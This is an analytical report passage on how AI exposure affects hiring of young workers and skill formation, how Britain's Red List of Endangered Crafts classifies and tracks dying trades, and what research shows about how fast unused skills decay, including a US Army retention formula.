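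Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compare employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs now employ 89 young people for every 100 in 2022, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would employ if they had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

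The widely quoted figure has changed because both the method and the data changed. The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 16% in November 2025. Those estimates adjusted for shocks to individual firms, but the 19% does not. The same unadjusted comparison gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap grew by four percentage points in 11 months, less than the six-point difference between 13% and 19%.

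Total headcounts would not have shown this. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%, only slightly less than the 6% for the whole sample. Young people left their jobs less often than before, and their exit rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere, so the gap came from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals. In the stock-and-flow model, this is a drop in inflow without a rise in the exit rate.

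The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment grew faster for experienced workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, and more slowly for young workers in jobs that rely on formal, documented knowledge. If that pattern lasts, employers will keep experienced workers for their tacit knowledge while hiring fewer of the young workers who would have learned it from them.

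Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares combinations of industry and state instead of occupations. In the most exposed fifth, adjusted employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped immediately. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but Tucker attributes this to a smaller employment base. A forecast of practitioner numbers depends more on how many people enter than on the hiring rate, so this recovery offers little reassurance.

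Whether AI caused the decline is still in dispute. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis flawed, and their work has drawn attention to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates reduce hiring, which hurts young workers most because they depend on new vacancies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a measure of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates, which barely changed the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, the measure is based on interest-rate shocks before 2020 that mostly affected goods production, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

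A general hiring slowdown could also look like a change specific to young workers. In a group that covers only ages 22 to 25, roughly a quarter turn 26 each year, so the group shrinks quickly when firms stop recruiting, while older groups keep receiving people from the one below. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, a paper of May 2026, reviews studies on both sides, including a cohort argument of this kind. Comparing young people in different occupations removes only part of the problem, because exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that need no degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, so the cohort effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

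The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also favours a broad slowdown to explain young people's weak job market. It reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in AI-exposed occupations. This is good evidence that something besides AI has weakened the market, but AI could still have contributed in some occupations.

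Job postings show a different pattern from payrolls. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) found that postings for AI-exposed occupations started to fall behind before 2022 and that the gap stabilised after 2023. Within those occupations, junior and senior postings moved broadly in parallel. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* found no drop in total postings at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI, though it did not look at specific occupations.

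Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then lost ground, returning by November 2022 to about their relative position in 2018 and 2019. The later fall of roughly 17 percentage points was therefore more than a return to normal. Part of the remaining disagreement may arise because job advertisements don't show who is hired. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reproduces figures from the job site Indeed for May 2026, in which people with at least three years' experience made 76% of applications for entry-level posts, and those with ten years or more made 30%. If employers prefer such applicants, the number of junior postings can stay steady while fewer beginners find work.

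Two other weaknesses concern the size of the effect. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls from about 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment may remove a bias, such as the damage the pandemic did to education, but it may also remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms. From 2022 to 2024 it shows a gap of about 13 points between the most and least exposed occupations, compared with about 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In professional, information and financial services the gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points respectively.

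Employers have probably hired fewer young people into exposed office jobs since 2022, but the size of the national decline is uncertain, and AI's share of it is even less certain. Whatever the cause, a gap has already opened in the age profile, because a person whom nobody hired in 2024 will not have ten years' experience in 2034. The cause does affect the forecast, since hiring should recover with the economy if interest rates or a hiring cycle reduced it, whereas automation could keep it low permanently.

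Even a permanent drop in intake would take a long time to show up in the number of practitioners. Suppose a profession holds steady at 10,000, with 1,000 entrants a year and a 10% annual exit rate, and its intake then falls by 20%. After three years it still has about 9,460 practitioners, a decline of little more than 5%, although it will eventually shrink to about 8,000.

### Why a graduate may not be a practitioner

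The model's throughput includes only people who can do the work without the machine. Colleges and employers count those who pass a course or complete probation. The two numbers can differ if AI did much of the trainees' practice work.

The best-known experiment took place in a Turkish high school in 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, assigned nearly a thousand students to practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group had only their textbooks and notes, and another could also use the language model GPT-4 through a standard chat interface. The rest had a tutor version of GPT-4. The researchers gave it the solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints instead of answers. All the students then sat an exam without any help.

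During practice, students with the standard version scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the standard version's users, many of whom had simply asked it for the answers, scored 17% lower than the textbook group. They did not think they had learned less. The tutor's users did about as well as the textbook group. Its hints prevented the harm, but the higher practice scores brought no measurable gain in learning.

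Something similar happened with adults who already knew how to program. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, had 52 software engineers complete a basic coding task with tools that were new to them. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about the task, against 67% for the others. The AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors, which is the skill a person needs most when checking or replacing an AI system.

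The engineers who asked the assistant to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored much better than those who handed over the task. But the engineers chose how to use it, and the most curious may have learned more under any conditions. The school experiment is stronger evidence that a tool's design can protect learning, because the researchers decided who got which version of the tutor.

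Both experiments tested people soon after they had practised, and neither followed anyone to professional competence. They show that a given amount of practice can teach less when AI does the hard part. Trainees might make up for this with more practice later, which would lengthen the training lag, or they might never make up for it, and fewer would become practitioners. GPT-4 often got the school problems wrong, which gave attentive students a reason to check its work. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so students now rarely have that reason.

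Medical educators distinguish never-skilling from mis-skilling, which *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes as acquiring a flawed competence that looks like genuine learning. The paper cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than those of students given no explanation, and the misled students' confidence no longer matched their accuracy. It also mentions a trainee doctor who struggled to explain the reasoning behind their flawless AI-written note. A supervisor who read only the note would have counted that doctor as competent.

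Finding out whether trainees can manage alone requires a test, because they may overrate their own ability. In a study of 157 first-year medical students that Tsim and colleagues cite, between 95% and 98% overrated their own performance with simulated patients, though the study did not involve AI help. A training programme that wants to know its real throughput would have to hold its final assessment without AI and include tasks in which something has gone wrong.

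Less hiring and weaker learning may also reinforce each other. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says that AI helps senior programmers work faster but can harm younger ones, who benefit from working alongside experts. If a profession hired 20% fewer beginners and the share of them who reached unaided competence fell by a quarter, throughput and the number of practitioners it could sustain would both fall by 40%, but hiring statistics would show only the 20% drop.

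## Craft trades: classifying risk by makers and trainees

Some traditional crafts have so few practitioners that a researcher can name nearly all of them, so counting them involves much less guesswork than the COBOL figures do. Since 2017 the British charity Heritage Crafts, formerly the Heritage Crafts Association, has published the Red List of Endangered Crafts, which uses counts of makers and trainees, along with other evidence, to classify crafts by the risk that nobody will practise them in the next generation. These trades lost most of their work to machines and cheap imports. The list is a working attempt at the kind of criterion that writers on AI have asked for, and it is old enough for its classifications to be checked against what happened.

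### How a craft gets its rating

The list covers crafts that rely on hand skill and traditional materials, and that people have practised for at least two successive generations. *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts* (Bertram, 2017) describes the first survey, which the charity ran on a grant of £7,650. It contacted about 700 organisations and individuals, found through lists of craft bodies, internet searches and recommendations. They could respond by editing a public website, filling in a questionnaire, sending an email or talking on the phone. The charity asked how many skilled makers and trainees each craft had, how endangered they thought it was, which of its skills were most at risk, and what obstacles it faced.

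The procedure has changed little. Heritage Crafts' *The Red List of Endangered Crafts* reports more than 900 contacts between September 2024 and May 2025, about three for each of the 285 crafts to be assessed, and not all of them will have replied. Nobody tests the makers, so the counts depend on what people in the trade know and choose to report. Bertram found it hard to know whom to ask about crafts that had no association, and some trades count part-timers while others don't.

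The charity then judges each craft's risk by considering these numbers alongside the average age of the makers, the chances to learn, whether the craft's situation is getting better or worse, and how worried the makers are. No fixed headcount separates the categories, because the counts are uncertain and crafts differ in how many people they need. As a rough guide, Bertram expected a craft with fewer than five practitioners to be critically endangered and one with more than a hundred to be viable.

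| Category | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Currently viable | Enough makers to pass the skills to the next generation |
| Endangered | Enough makers for now, but serious concerns about the future, such as a shrinking market or ageing makers |
| Critically endangered | A serious risk that nobody in the UK will practise the craft, for instance because there is little training or no way to pass it on |
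| Extirpated | Nobody in the UK practises the craft any longer |

The last category was called "extinct" until the 2023 edition. Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions*, the announcement of the 2025 edition, calls it "extirpated (locally extinct)", biologists' term for a species that has disappeared from one area but may live elsewhere. In the early editions, the category included only crafts that had ended within the past generation. The first edition also had a "data deficient" category for eight crafts. Two years later the charity rated five of them as endangered, so missing data did not mean that a craft was safe.

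Judgement can count for more than the number of makers when a craft's risk is classified. Carpenter (2019), in *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts*, rated watchmaking as critically endangered although nearly 20 people still made a living from it. A qualified technician needs another three to five years to become a master, and there were few masters to learn from. Arrowsmithing had a lower rating at about the same time, with at least five full-time makers and half a dozen or more part-timers, according to BBC News' *The traditional crafts in danger of dying out*. By 2023 the charity behind the Red List had also moved arrowsmithing up to critically endangered.

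Reverse glass sign painting, the craft behind the gilded windows of Victorian pubs, shows why the charity looks beyond the number of learners. Carpenter found one person in the UK who could teach all of the craft's skills. He had taught more than 300 students, but none had mastered them all.

### Species and languages

The craft list borrowed its categories from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which uses numerical rules. A species counts as critically endangered if fewer than 50 mature individuals remain, or if its population has fallen by a set share, typically at least 80%, over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. It also qualifies if its modelled chance of extinction in the wild over the same period is at least 50%. Other rules cover shrinking ranges and small populations in decline, and a species needs to meet only one of the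 rules.

Mature individuals are those able to reproduce, so the nearest equivalent in a craft is a maker able to teach. A cut-off of 50 would be too crude for crafts because it would put a trade with 40 makers in the same group as one with two. One master can also train several apprentices, and a craft does not suffer from inbreeding. The rule about decline would suit crafts better. The charity would have to publish a headcount for each craft in every edition, and a fall from 40 makers to eight would then count as a warning, whatever the makers thought of their prospects.

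Linguists pay more attention to who is learning. The first factor in UNESCO's 2003 scale is transmission between generations. A language is "safe" on this factor if people of all ages speak it, and "definitely endangered" once children no longer learn it at home. It is "severely endangered" when its speakers are mostly grandparents and older, and "critically endangered" when the youngest are great-grandparents. A language with 100,000 speakers can therefore be in danger if children are not learning it.

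The equivalent for a craft would be the age of its youngest fully competent maker. In 2019 every British maker of shoe lasts, the wooden forms around which shoemakers build a shoe, was over 50. Students came from as far away as Australia and South Korea to learn, but Carpenter found too little support in Britain to train British successors. But a missing generation is less worrying for a craft than for a language, because adults can take up a trade late. Derek Staines, a mechanical engineer, made his first orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, after he retired in 2004. By 2020 his son was thought to be the only full-time professional orrery maker in the UK.

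### Rising totals

The number of critically endangered crafts has more than quadrupled since 2017, while the number of crafts assessed has grown by 69%. The later totals come from Carpenter and from *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025), a notice from IHBC, the professional body for building conservation.

| Edition | Crafts assessed | Critically endangered | Share of those assessed | Endangered |
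|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 169 | 17 | 10% | 45 |
| 2019 | 212 | 36 | 17% | 70 |
| 2023 | 259 | 62 | 24% | 84 |
| 2025 | 285 | 72 | 25% | 93 |

The rising share would prove decline only if the added crafts were a representative sample. People are more likely to report a craft to a Red List if it worries them than if it is thriving. Of the 22 crafts that joined the critical category in 2019, 16 were new to the survey.

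Some of these came from dividing an older entry. The first edition rated papermaking as viable. The second kept that rating for studio papermaking but listed commercial handmade papermaking separately as critically endangered. It split studio and industrial pottery in the same way. These divisions made the list more accurate, because a large number of hobbyists can obscure the decline of a commercial trade, but they also raised the total without any maker leaving the craft.

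Among crafts that the charity had already covered in 2017, five deteriorated enough to become critically endangered by 2019 and three left the category. Sieve and riddle making also entered the category, but as a recovery from "extinct". The number of critically endangered crafts in this group therefore rose from 17 to 20. The full 2019 total of 36 includes crafts that the charity had not covered in 2017.

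The number of crafts in the critical category rose from 62 in 2023 to 72 in 2025, and the whole net increase seems to have come from wider coverage. Besom broom, glove and rake making moved into the category, but the making of hazel baskets, sporrans and withy pots (willow traps for crabs) moved out, so the net increase matches the number of newly assessed crafts. IHBC gives nine of these, while the charity's announcement lists ten, which fits the rise. Two are the Irish and Welsh vernacular forms of thatching, a craft that earlier editions had rated as viable overall.

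The histories of individual crafts give better evidence of real decline. Glove making was viable in 2017, endangered in 2019 and critically endangered in 2025. Organ building was viable in the first two editions and is now endangered. The charity could measure the trend properly by tracking the original 169 crafts as a fixed group and reporting separately how many had moved to a higher or lower risk category.

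### The forecasts since 2017

None of the 17 crafts that Heritage Crafts rated as critically endangered in 2017 had died out by 2025. Two, coachbuilding and paper marbling, moved to endangered in 2019 and had not returned to the critical category by 2023. Hat block making, which produces the wooden forms for shaping hats, also improved in 2019, but Culture in Crisis reported that it had worsened again by 2023. The other 14 remained critically endangered: clay pipes, hand-carved clog soles, horse collars, Devon stave baskets, fans, fore-edge painting (pictures on the page edges of a book), metal thread, parchment, pianos, planes, saws, spades, swill baskets and oak bark tanning. Heritage Crafts moved none of the 17 to a safer category in 2025.

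Even the improvement in coachbuilding partly reflects a change in categories. The 2017 entry covered "coachbuilding and wagon making". The 2019 list classed coachbuilding as endangered and added a separate entry for wainwrighting, the making of wagons, as critically endangered.

None of the 17 crafts had disappeared after eight years, but the forecast was for a generation. If each craft had a one in six chance of disappearing in those eight years, independently of the others, all 17 would survive only about 5% of the time, so the true risk was probably no higher than one in six. Yet that risk, repeated every eight years, would still eliminate more than 40% of the crafts in 25 years. The record therefore rules out a rapid collapse but is weak evidence on whether the long-term warning was right.

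The list's predictions are hard to check because the list is also meant to help prevent the losses. Its Endangered Crafts Fund, which started in 2019, had supported 79 projects by May 2025, and some crafts may have survived because of the warning. Doctors have the same difficulty judging a prognosis after treating the patient.

Two crafts have joined the lost category since the first edition, and neither had its own entry in 2017. One was mouth-blown flat glass for windows. Contemporary Glass Society's *Three glass crafts join HCA’s ‘critically endangered’ list* (2021) announced its first rating, and the only UK producer, English Antique Glass in Birmingham, stopped making it the following year. The warning was correct but came very late. The company stopped under pressure to reduce its workshop space, which no count of makers or trainees would have predicted. By 2025 the glassblower Elliot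 Walker was working to revive the craft with the charity's support.

The other was the making of moulds and deckles for handmade paper. Bertram mentioned a shortage of mould makers only as a difficulty for papermakers, whose own craft the first edition called viable. The last UK mould maker had already retired by then.

### Sieves and riddles

A riddle is a coarse sieve with a hand-woven wire mesh. Gardeners use riddles to remove stones from soil, and fishermen use them to sort cockles. Mike Turnock made riddles for over fifty years at Hill & Sons in Whaley Bridge, Derbyshire, and by the late 2000s he was the last person in the UK making them.

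Turnock's first attempt to hand over the craft seemed to succeed. In 2010 Robin Wood, whose visit to the workshop had helped prompt the founding of Heritage Crafts, announced that Turnock was training Damien Bramhall, a lorry driver who had read about him in a local newspaper. Wood called it "saving our first Heritage Craft from extinction". Bramhall took over that September and brought in a partner. According to his profile on Theo Paphitis SBS, a network for small businesses, they were supplying some of the country's leading garden centres after about two years of setbacks. But Teign Maritime Shanty Festival's *Shanty Festival Weekend Riddle* dates the end of the craft to 2013, and the first Red List classed it as extinct. Training a successor was not enough while the whole trade depended on one firm.

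Steve Overthrow, a vintage-car mechanic and amateur woodturner from Somerset, read about the loss in June 2017 and lost his own job a week later. Gardens Illustrated's *Sieves and riddles* describes how he built his own tools. He steamed strips of ash in a plywood box attached to a wallpaper stripper, bent them around an old beer keg, and turned a patio scraper into a tool for separating the wires. He spoiled a lot of wood before he made a usable sieve.

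Then Turnock's sister saw one of Overthrow's posts online and put the two men in touch. Turnock taught him about the grades of wire and showed him how to make the tool that tightens a finished mesh. In Homo Faber's *Steve Overthrow*, Overthrow says he could not have found this knowledge anywhere else. He opened his business in 2019, about two years after he first read about the craft. Meanwhile, Colin Davies, a cockle fisherman from Swansea, had also begun making riddles after seeing a television report about the Red List.

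"Extinct" therefore described a craft that had no active makers but that one retired man, Turnock, still knew. Overthrow would probably have made a sieve without Turnock, since he had worked out the steaming and bending himself, but to match the old quality he needed details that Turnock still remembered. If he had started ten years later, he might have had to rediscover those details by trial and error. The revival also remains small, and sieve and riddle making was still critically endangered in 2023.

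### Paper moulds and survival abroad

A papermaker dips a mould, a wooden frame covered with wire mesh, into a vat of pulp and lifts out a sheet. Ron Macdonald joined the Maidstone firm E. Amies and Son in 1948 and served a five-year apprenticeship. By 2006 he was the only person in Britain who still made moulds, according to Industrial Archaeology Recordings' *Hand Made Paper Moulds*. He wove the mesh on a loom the firm had built in 1889.

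Macdonald trained a successor, Serge Pirard, a Belgian who worked for Coca-Cola and who moved the loom to Belgium when Macdonald retired at the end of 2016. Macdonald died in November 2017, and the 2019 Red List declared mould and deckle making extinct in the UK. Commercial handmade papermaking was down to two British sites, and Carpenter blamed some of its difficulties on the loss of the craft, because other moulds were not as good.

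Britain had lost the ability to make moulds, but its papermakers could still order them from Pirard. Cricket balls are a similar case. The Museum of English Rural Life's *Heritage Crafts at Risk* explains that balls marked "Made in England" come from India and Pakistan and are only finished in the UK. A cricketer would hardly notice the loss, but if the country wanted to make its own balls during a trade dispute, it would have nobody to do it.

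A craft skill that has died out in one country can still be recovered, though slowly, if makers abroad practise it. David Adrian Smith, a master of reverse glass sign painting, travelled to the United States to perfect his skills and then revived several that had disappeared from the UK. By 2025 Heritage Crafts had classified his craft as "resurgent", a new category. The UK can also lose makers to other countries. British watchmakers sometimes leave to work in Switzerland, which has its own shortage.

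The IUCN distinguishes "regionally extinct" from "extinct", and its guidelines let assessors lower a species' regional risk rating if animals from neighbouring populations are likely to move in. A craft assessor could likewise lower a craft's rating if foreign makers are willing to teach and could train enough people by the deadline.

A craft's survival abroad can also be fragile. Pirard left his job in 2021 to make moulds full time and had more orders than he could fill. He died in July 2024, aged 49. The obituary *RIP Serge Pirard, mould maker (1974–2024)* (2024) calls him the last fully trained mould maker in the English tradition. The workforce's average age would not have revealed the risk, because he was the whole workforce and his age suggested another 15 years of work.

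The loom, Macdonald's tools and notes, and a 28-minute film of him at work still existed when Pirard died. A skilled woodworker might reconstruct the craft from them, though without a fully trained maker to point out mistakes. Mould making was already in the lowest category of a list that covers only the United Kingdom, so its rating did not change.

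## How fast unused skills decay

Mike Turnock still remembered enough about making riddles to teach a newcomer about seven years after he handed over his workshop. Not every retired practitioner would be as useful, so planners need to know how quickly a skill fades without use to estimate how many could still do the work. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1900s.

### How researchers measure decay

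Researchers train people on a task, record their scores at the end of training, and test them again after weeks or months without practice. The first experimenters often tested themselves. Tatel describes a 1913 study in which the investigators learned to type over five months of daily practice. One of them, Hill, returned to the typewriter after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these early studies usually fell short of their old level at first, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

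Typing speeds and surgical errors come in different units, so researchers convert each drop into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary:

d = (average score at the retest − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

If trainees average 80 points at the end of a course, with a standard deviation of 10, and average 72 six months later, d is −0.8. A trainee who was average at the end of the course and then lost one standard deviation would score at about the 16th percentile of the end-of-course scores.

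The other common measure is the pass rate, the share of people who still meet a fixed standard. Tatel left out studies that reported only pass rates, because they don't distinguish someone who barely passed from someone close to expert level. That makes sense for measuring an average decline, but a practitioner count depends on how many people would pass.

Both measures can understate the loss. People may preserve their accuracy at the retest by working more slowly. Some practise during the gap without the researchers' knowledge, and others relearn the task during the test. In 378 of the 1,352 results Tatel collected, people performed better after the gap than before it. Most of these gaps lasted a week or less, and the retest may then have served as more training, but 122 were longer.

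### What the meta-analyses found

The standard estimate used to come from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which drew 189 data points from 53 articles. It found almost no loss within a day, but an effect size (d) of −1.4 after more than a year, which would put an average trainee at about the 8th percentile of the original scores. Half of the data points came from gaps of a week or less and only 2% from gaps of over a year, so the −1.4, its best-known figure, was based on three or four results.

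The losses did not grow steadily with time either. In the figures that Tatel reproduces, people lost about 1.5 SD after 8 to 14 days but only 0.65 after one to three months. Skills do not recover by themselves, so this is probably because the results for each period came from different studies with different tasks. Tatel repeated the analysis with studies from the same era but included only skills with a motor component. The loss of accuracy within a week was then 0.13 SD, compared with about 1.0 in the original analysis. Arthur and colleagues had included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people may forget much faster than first aid.

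*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) pooled 111 results from research relevant to workplace training and found an average loss of 0.38 SD. The loss was 0.08 SD within a day and ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 SD over longer gaps in practice, with no clear linear relation between the length of the gap and the size of the loss. However, Wang's regression, which accounted for other factors, linked longer gaps to greater decay. According to Tatel, none of the gaps exceeded 180 days, so the data could not show a trend over years.

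The 2025 meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, treated time as a continuous variable instead of sorting results into bands. People lost 0.08 SD a month where studies scored accuracy and 0.06 where they scored speed or a mixture. Tatel's thesis, an earlier version of the same work, shows how these rates lead to the half-lives of 6.5, 13 and 11 months:

| Measure | Average gain from training (SD) | Loss at the start of the fitted line (SD) | Further loss per month (SD) | Time until half the gain is gone |
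|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 6.5 months |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 13 months |
| Mixed | 2.47 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 11 months |

Half the accuracy gain is about 0.75 SD. The fitted line starts with a loss of 0.25 SD, and losing the other 0.5 SD takes a little over six months at 0.08 SD a month. Speed seems to last twice as long, but the monthly losses in speed and accuracy are too close to tell apart statistically. Much of the difference arises because training improved speed more, so people had to lose more speed before half the gain was gone.

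These averages are a poor guide to any particular job. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results and 5% of that between speed results. Accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones. It also declined more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the task. People tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because they had put more effort into learning them.

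### Half the gain and half the people

How many people fail once half the average gain is gone depends on how far above the pass mark they were when they finished training. Suppose scores follow a bell curve whose spread stays the same, and the average falls by 0.75 SD, half the typical gain in accuracy:

| Share who pass at the end of training | Share who pass after losing half the average gain |
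|---|---|
| 98% | 90% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 50% | 23% |

Most people still pass the easiest test, but the pass rate on the hardest test falls by more than half. An employer who knows only the half-life of the gain cannot tell which case applies.

Average scores and pass rates diverged in a US Army field experiment in the 1980s. Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues (1985), in *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills*, trained about 140 artillery soldiers at Fort Ord, California, on 22 tasks until each soldier had done every task without error. They retested the soldiers after about two, five and seven months. One task, choosing the right ammunition for a series of fire commands, had ten steps, and a soldier had to get all of them right to pass.

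After five months, soldiers got 68.6% of the steps right on average, but only 9.1% of the soldiers passed. On their first attempt, before the training, they had averaged 83% of the steps and about 35% had passed. Soldiers had therefore kept more than two thirds of the skill if measured by steps, less than a tenth if measured by pass rate, and none of what the training had added if compared with their first attempt.

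The number of steps may also explain why researchers disagree about complex tasks. Tatel found that people retained these better, but *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training* (Stothard and Nicholson, 2001), a review for the Australian army, cites US Army studies in which people forgot tasks faster when they had more steps. If people have a 98% chance of remembering each step, independently of the others, about 90% of them will complete a five-step task without error, but only 67% will complete a 20-step task without error. A long task can therefore have a lower pass rate than a short one even if people remember its individual steps just as well.

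### Three forgetting curves

To estimate what is left after several years, planners have to assume a shape for the decline. A straight line takes away the same amount each month. Exponential decay takes away the same proportion of whatever remains, as with radioactive material. Under a power law, the proportion lost each month shrinks over time, so most of the forgetting happens early. If R is the share of the training gain that remains after t months, and half is gone after 6.5 months, the three curves are:

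- Linear: R = 1 − t / 13
- Exponential: R = 0.5^(t / 6.5)
- Power law: R = (1 + t)^(−0.344)

| Time without practice | Linear | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 73% | 62% |
| 6.5 months | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 8% | 28% | 41% |
| 2 years | 0% | 8% | 33% |
| 5 years | 0% | 0.2% | 24% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0.0003% | 19% |

At three months the curves are within 15 percentage points of each other, a gap that the scatter in most studies could easily hide. After ten years, a former practitioner is back to the level of a beginner in the first two curves, but keeps about a fifth of the gain in the third, the power law. With time measured in weeks instead of months, a power law that still passes through 50% at 6.5 months leaves 28% after ten years.

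Tatel's results cannot show which curve is right. Of the 493 gaps between training and retest in the main dataset, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Tatel also excluded the two longest gaps, of five and ten years, from the monthly estimate because they would have distorted it. Curves fitted the accuracy results better than a straight line, but they implied that skill would rise again at some point without practice, so Tatel kept the straight line.

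That line is usable for about the first year. It predicts that accuracy would lose its whole training gain after roughly 16 months, and that by 24 months people would be considerably worse than before training. After ten years, the predicted loss would be more than six times the original gain. The line also starts with a loss of 0.25 SD at zero months. A straight line drawn through a curve that falls steeply and then levels off would also start too low, so this is weak evidence that decay follows something like a power law.

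Memory research also supports a curve that falls quickly and then flattens. Stothard and Nicholson report that a power law is the generally accepted description of forgetting because it fits the most data. But most of those data come from memory tests, and researchers have assumed that the same curve applies to more complex work. They also cite a reanalysis of 205 sets of forgetting data in which power, logarithmic and hyperbolic curves fitted equally well. The hyperbolic curve, which has the same general shape, was the simplest of the three.

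A power law can also appear in a group's average when no individual follows one. If half the people in a group lose half their skill every month and the other half take a year to lose that much, the group's average skill falls by 28% in the first month. In the twelfth month it falls by less than 6% of what remains, because the fast forgetters have almost nothing left to lose. The average declines more slowly over time even though each person loses the same percentage of their remaining skill each month. Stothard and Nicholson note that researchers have checked for this effect in some well-known data and still found that a power law fitted best.

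The shape of the decay curve also affects how much refresher training an employer has to provide. Stothard and Nicholson simulated a force that retrains soldiers whenever their proficiency drops below a minimum. With exponential decay, doubling the required level more than doubled the share of time soldiers spent in training. With linear decay, a low standard took as much training time to maintain as a high one. The review calls this result unlikely and probably a sign that skills do not decay linearly. The curves were hypothetical, so the simulation does not provide an actual training schedule.

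### The US Army's prediction method

*User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) lets a commander estimate how fast soldiers will forget a particular task without training a group and waiting a year. Someone who knows the task answers up to ten questions about it and adds up the points. A higher score predicts slower forgetting. The last column below scores an invented task, coupling a trailer to a lorry and reversing it into a bay.

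| Question | Points | Trailer task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do soldiers use a manual or other memory aid? | Yes 1, no 0 | 0 |
| 2. How good is the aid? | Excellent 56, very good 25, marginally good 2, poor 1 | Skip |
| 3. How many steps does the task have? | One 25, two to five 14, six to ten 12, more than ten 0 | 12 |
| 4. How many steps must follow a set order? | None 10, all 5, some 0 | 5 |
| 5. How many steps show whether the soldier is doing the task correctly? | All 22, most 19, a few 11, none 0 | 19 |
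| 6. Is there a time limit? | None 40, fairly easy to meet 35, difficult to meet 0 | 35 |
| 7. How much thinking does the task need? | Almost none 37, simple 28, complex 3, very complex 0 | 28 |
| 8. How many facts must soldiers memorise? | None 20, one to three 18, four to eight 13, more than eight 0 | 13 |
| 9. How hard are the facts to remember? | No facts 34, not hard 31, somewhat hard 12, very hard 0 | 12 |
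| 10. How much motor skill does the task need? | None 2, a little 0, considerable 16, very great 3 | 16 |
| Total | | 140 |

If the aid is excellent, the user skips questions 3 to 5, because a soldier can then simply follow the instructions. The user looks up the total in a table, which gives the percentage of soldiers in a unit who should still be able to do the task after a given number of weeks or months. The technical report by Rose and colleagues gives the formula:

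Percentage still able = 100 × ((score − 80) / 100)^(weeks / 8)

For a score of 140, the fraction in brackets is 0.6. After eight weeks, 60% of soldiers should still be able to do the task. After 16 weeks the figure is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, which is the manual's own example. This is exponential decay, so the half-life stays the same throughout. It is 8 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.6, or about 11 weeks. The formula gives very different results for other scores:

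| Score | After 8 weeks | After 16 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks | Half-life of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% | 3 weeks |
| 120 | 40% | 16% | 5% | 0.3% | 6 weeks |
| 140 | 60% | 36% | 19% | 4% | 11 weeks |
| 160 | 80% | 64% | 48% | 23% | 25 weeks |
| 170 | 90% | 81% | 71% | 50% | 53 weeks |

These half-lives describe the number of people who pass, so they suit a practitioner count better than the half-lives of average gain do. They also show that a single figure for "skill decay" can mean little, because two tasks in the same job could have half-lives of three weeks and a year.

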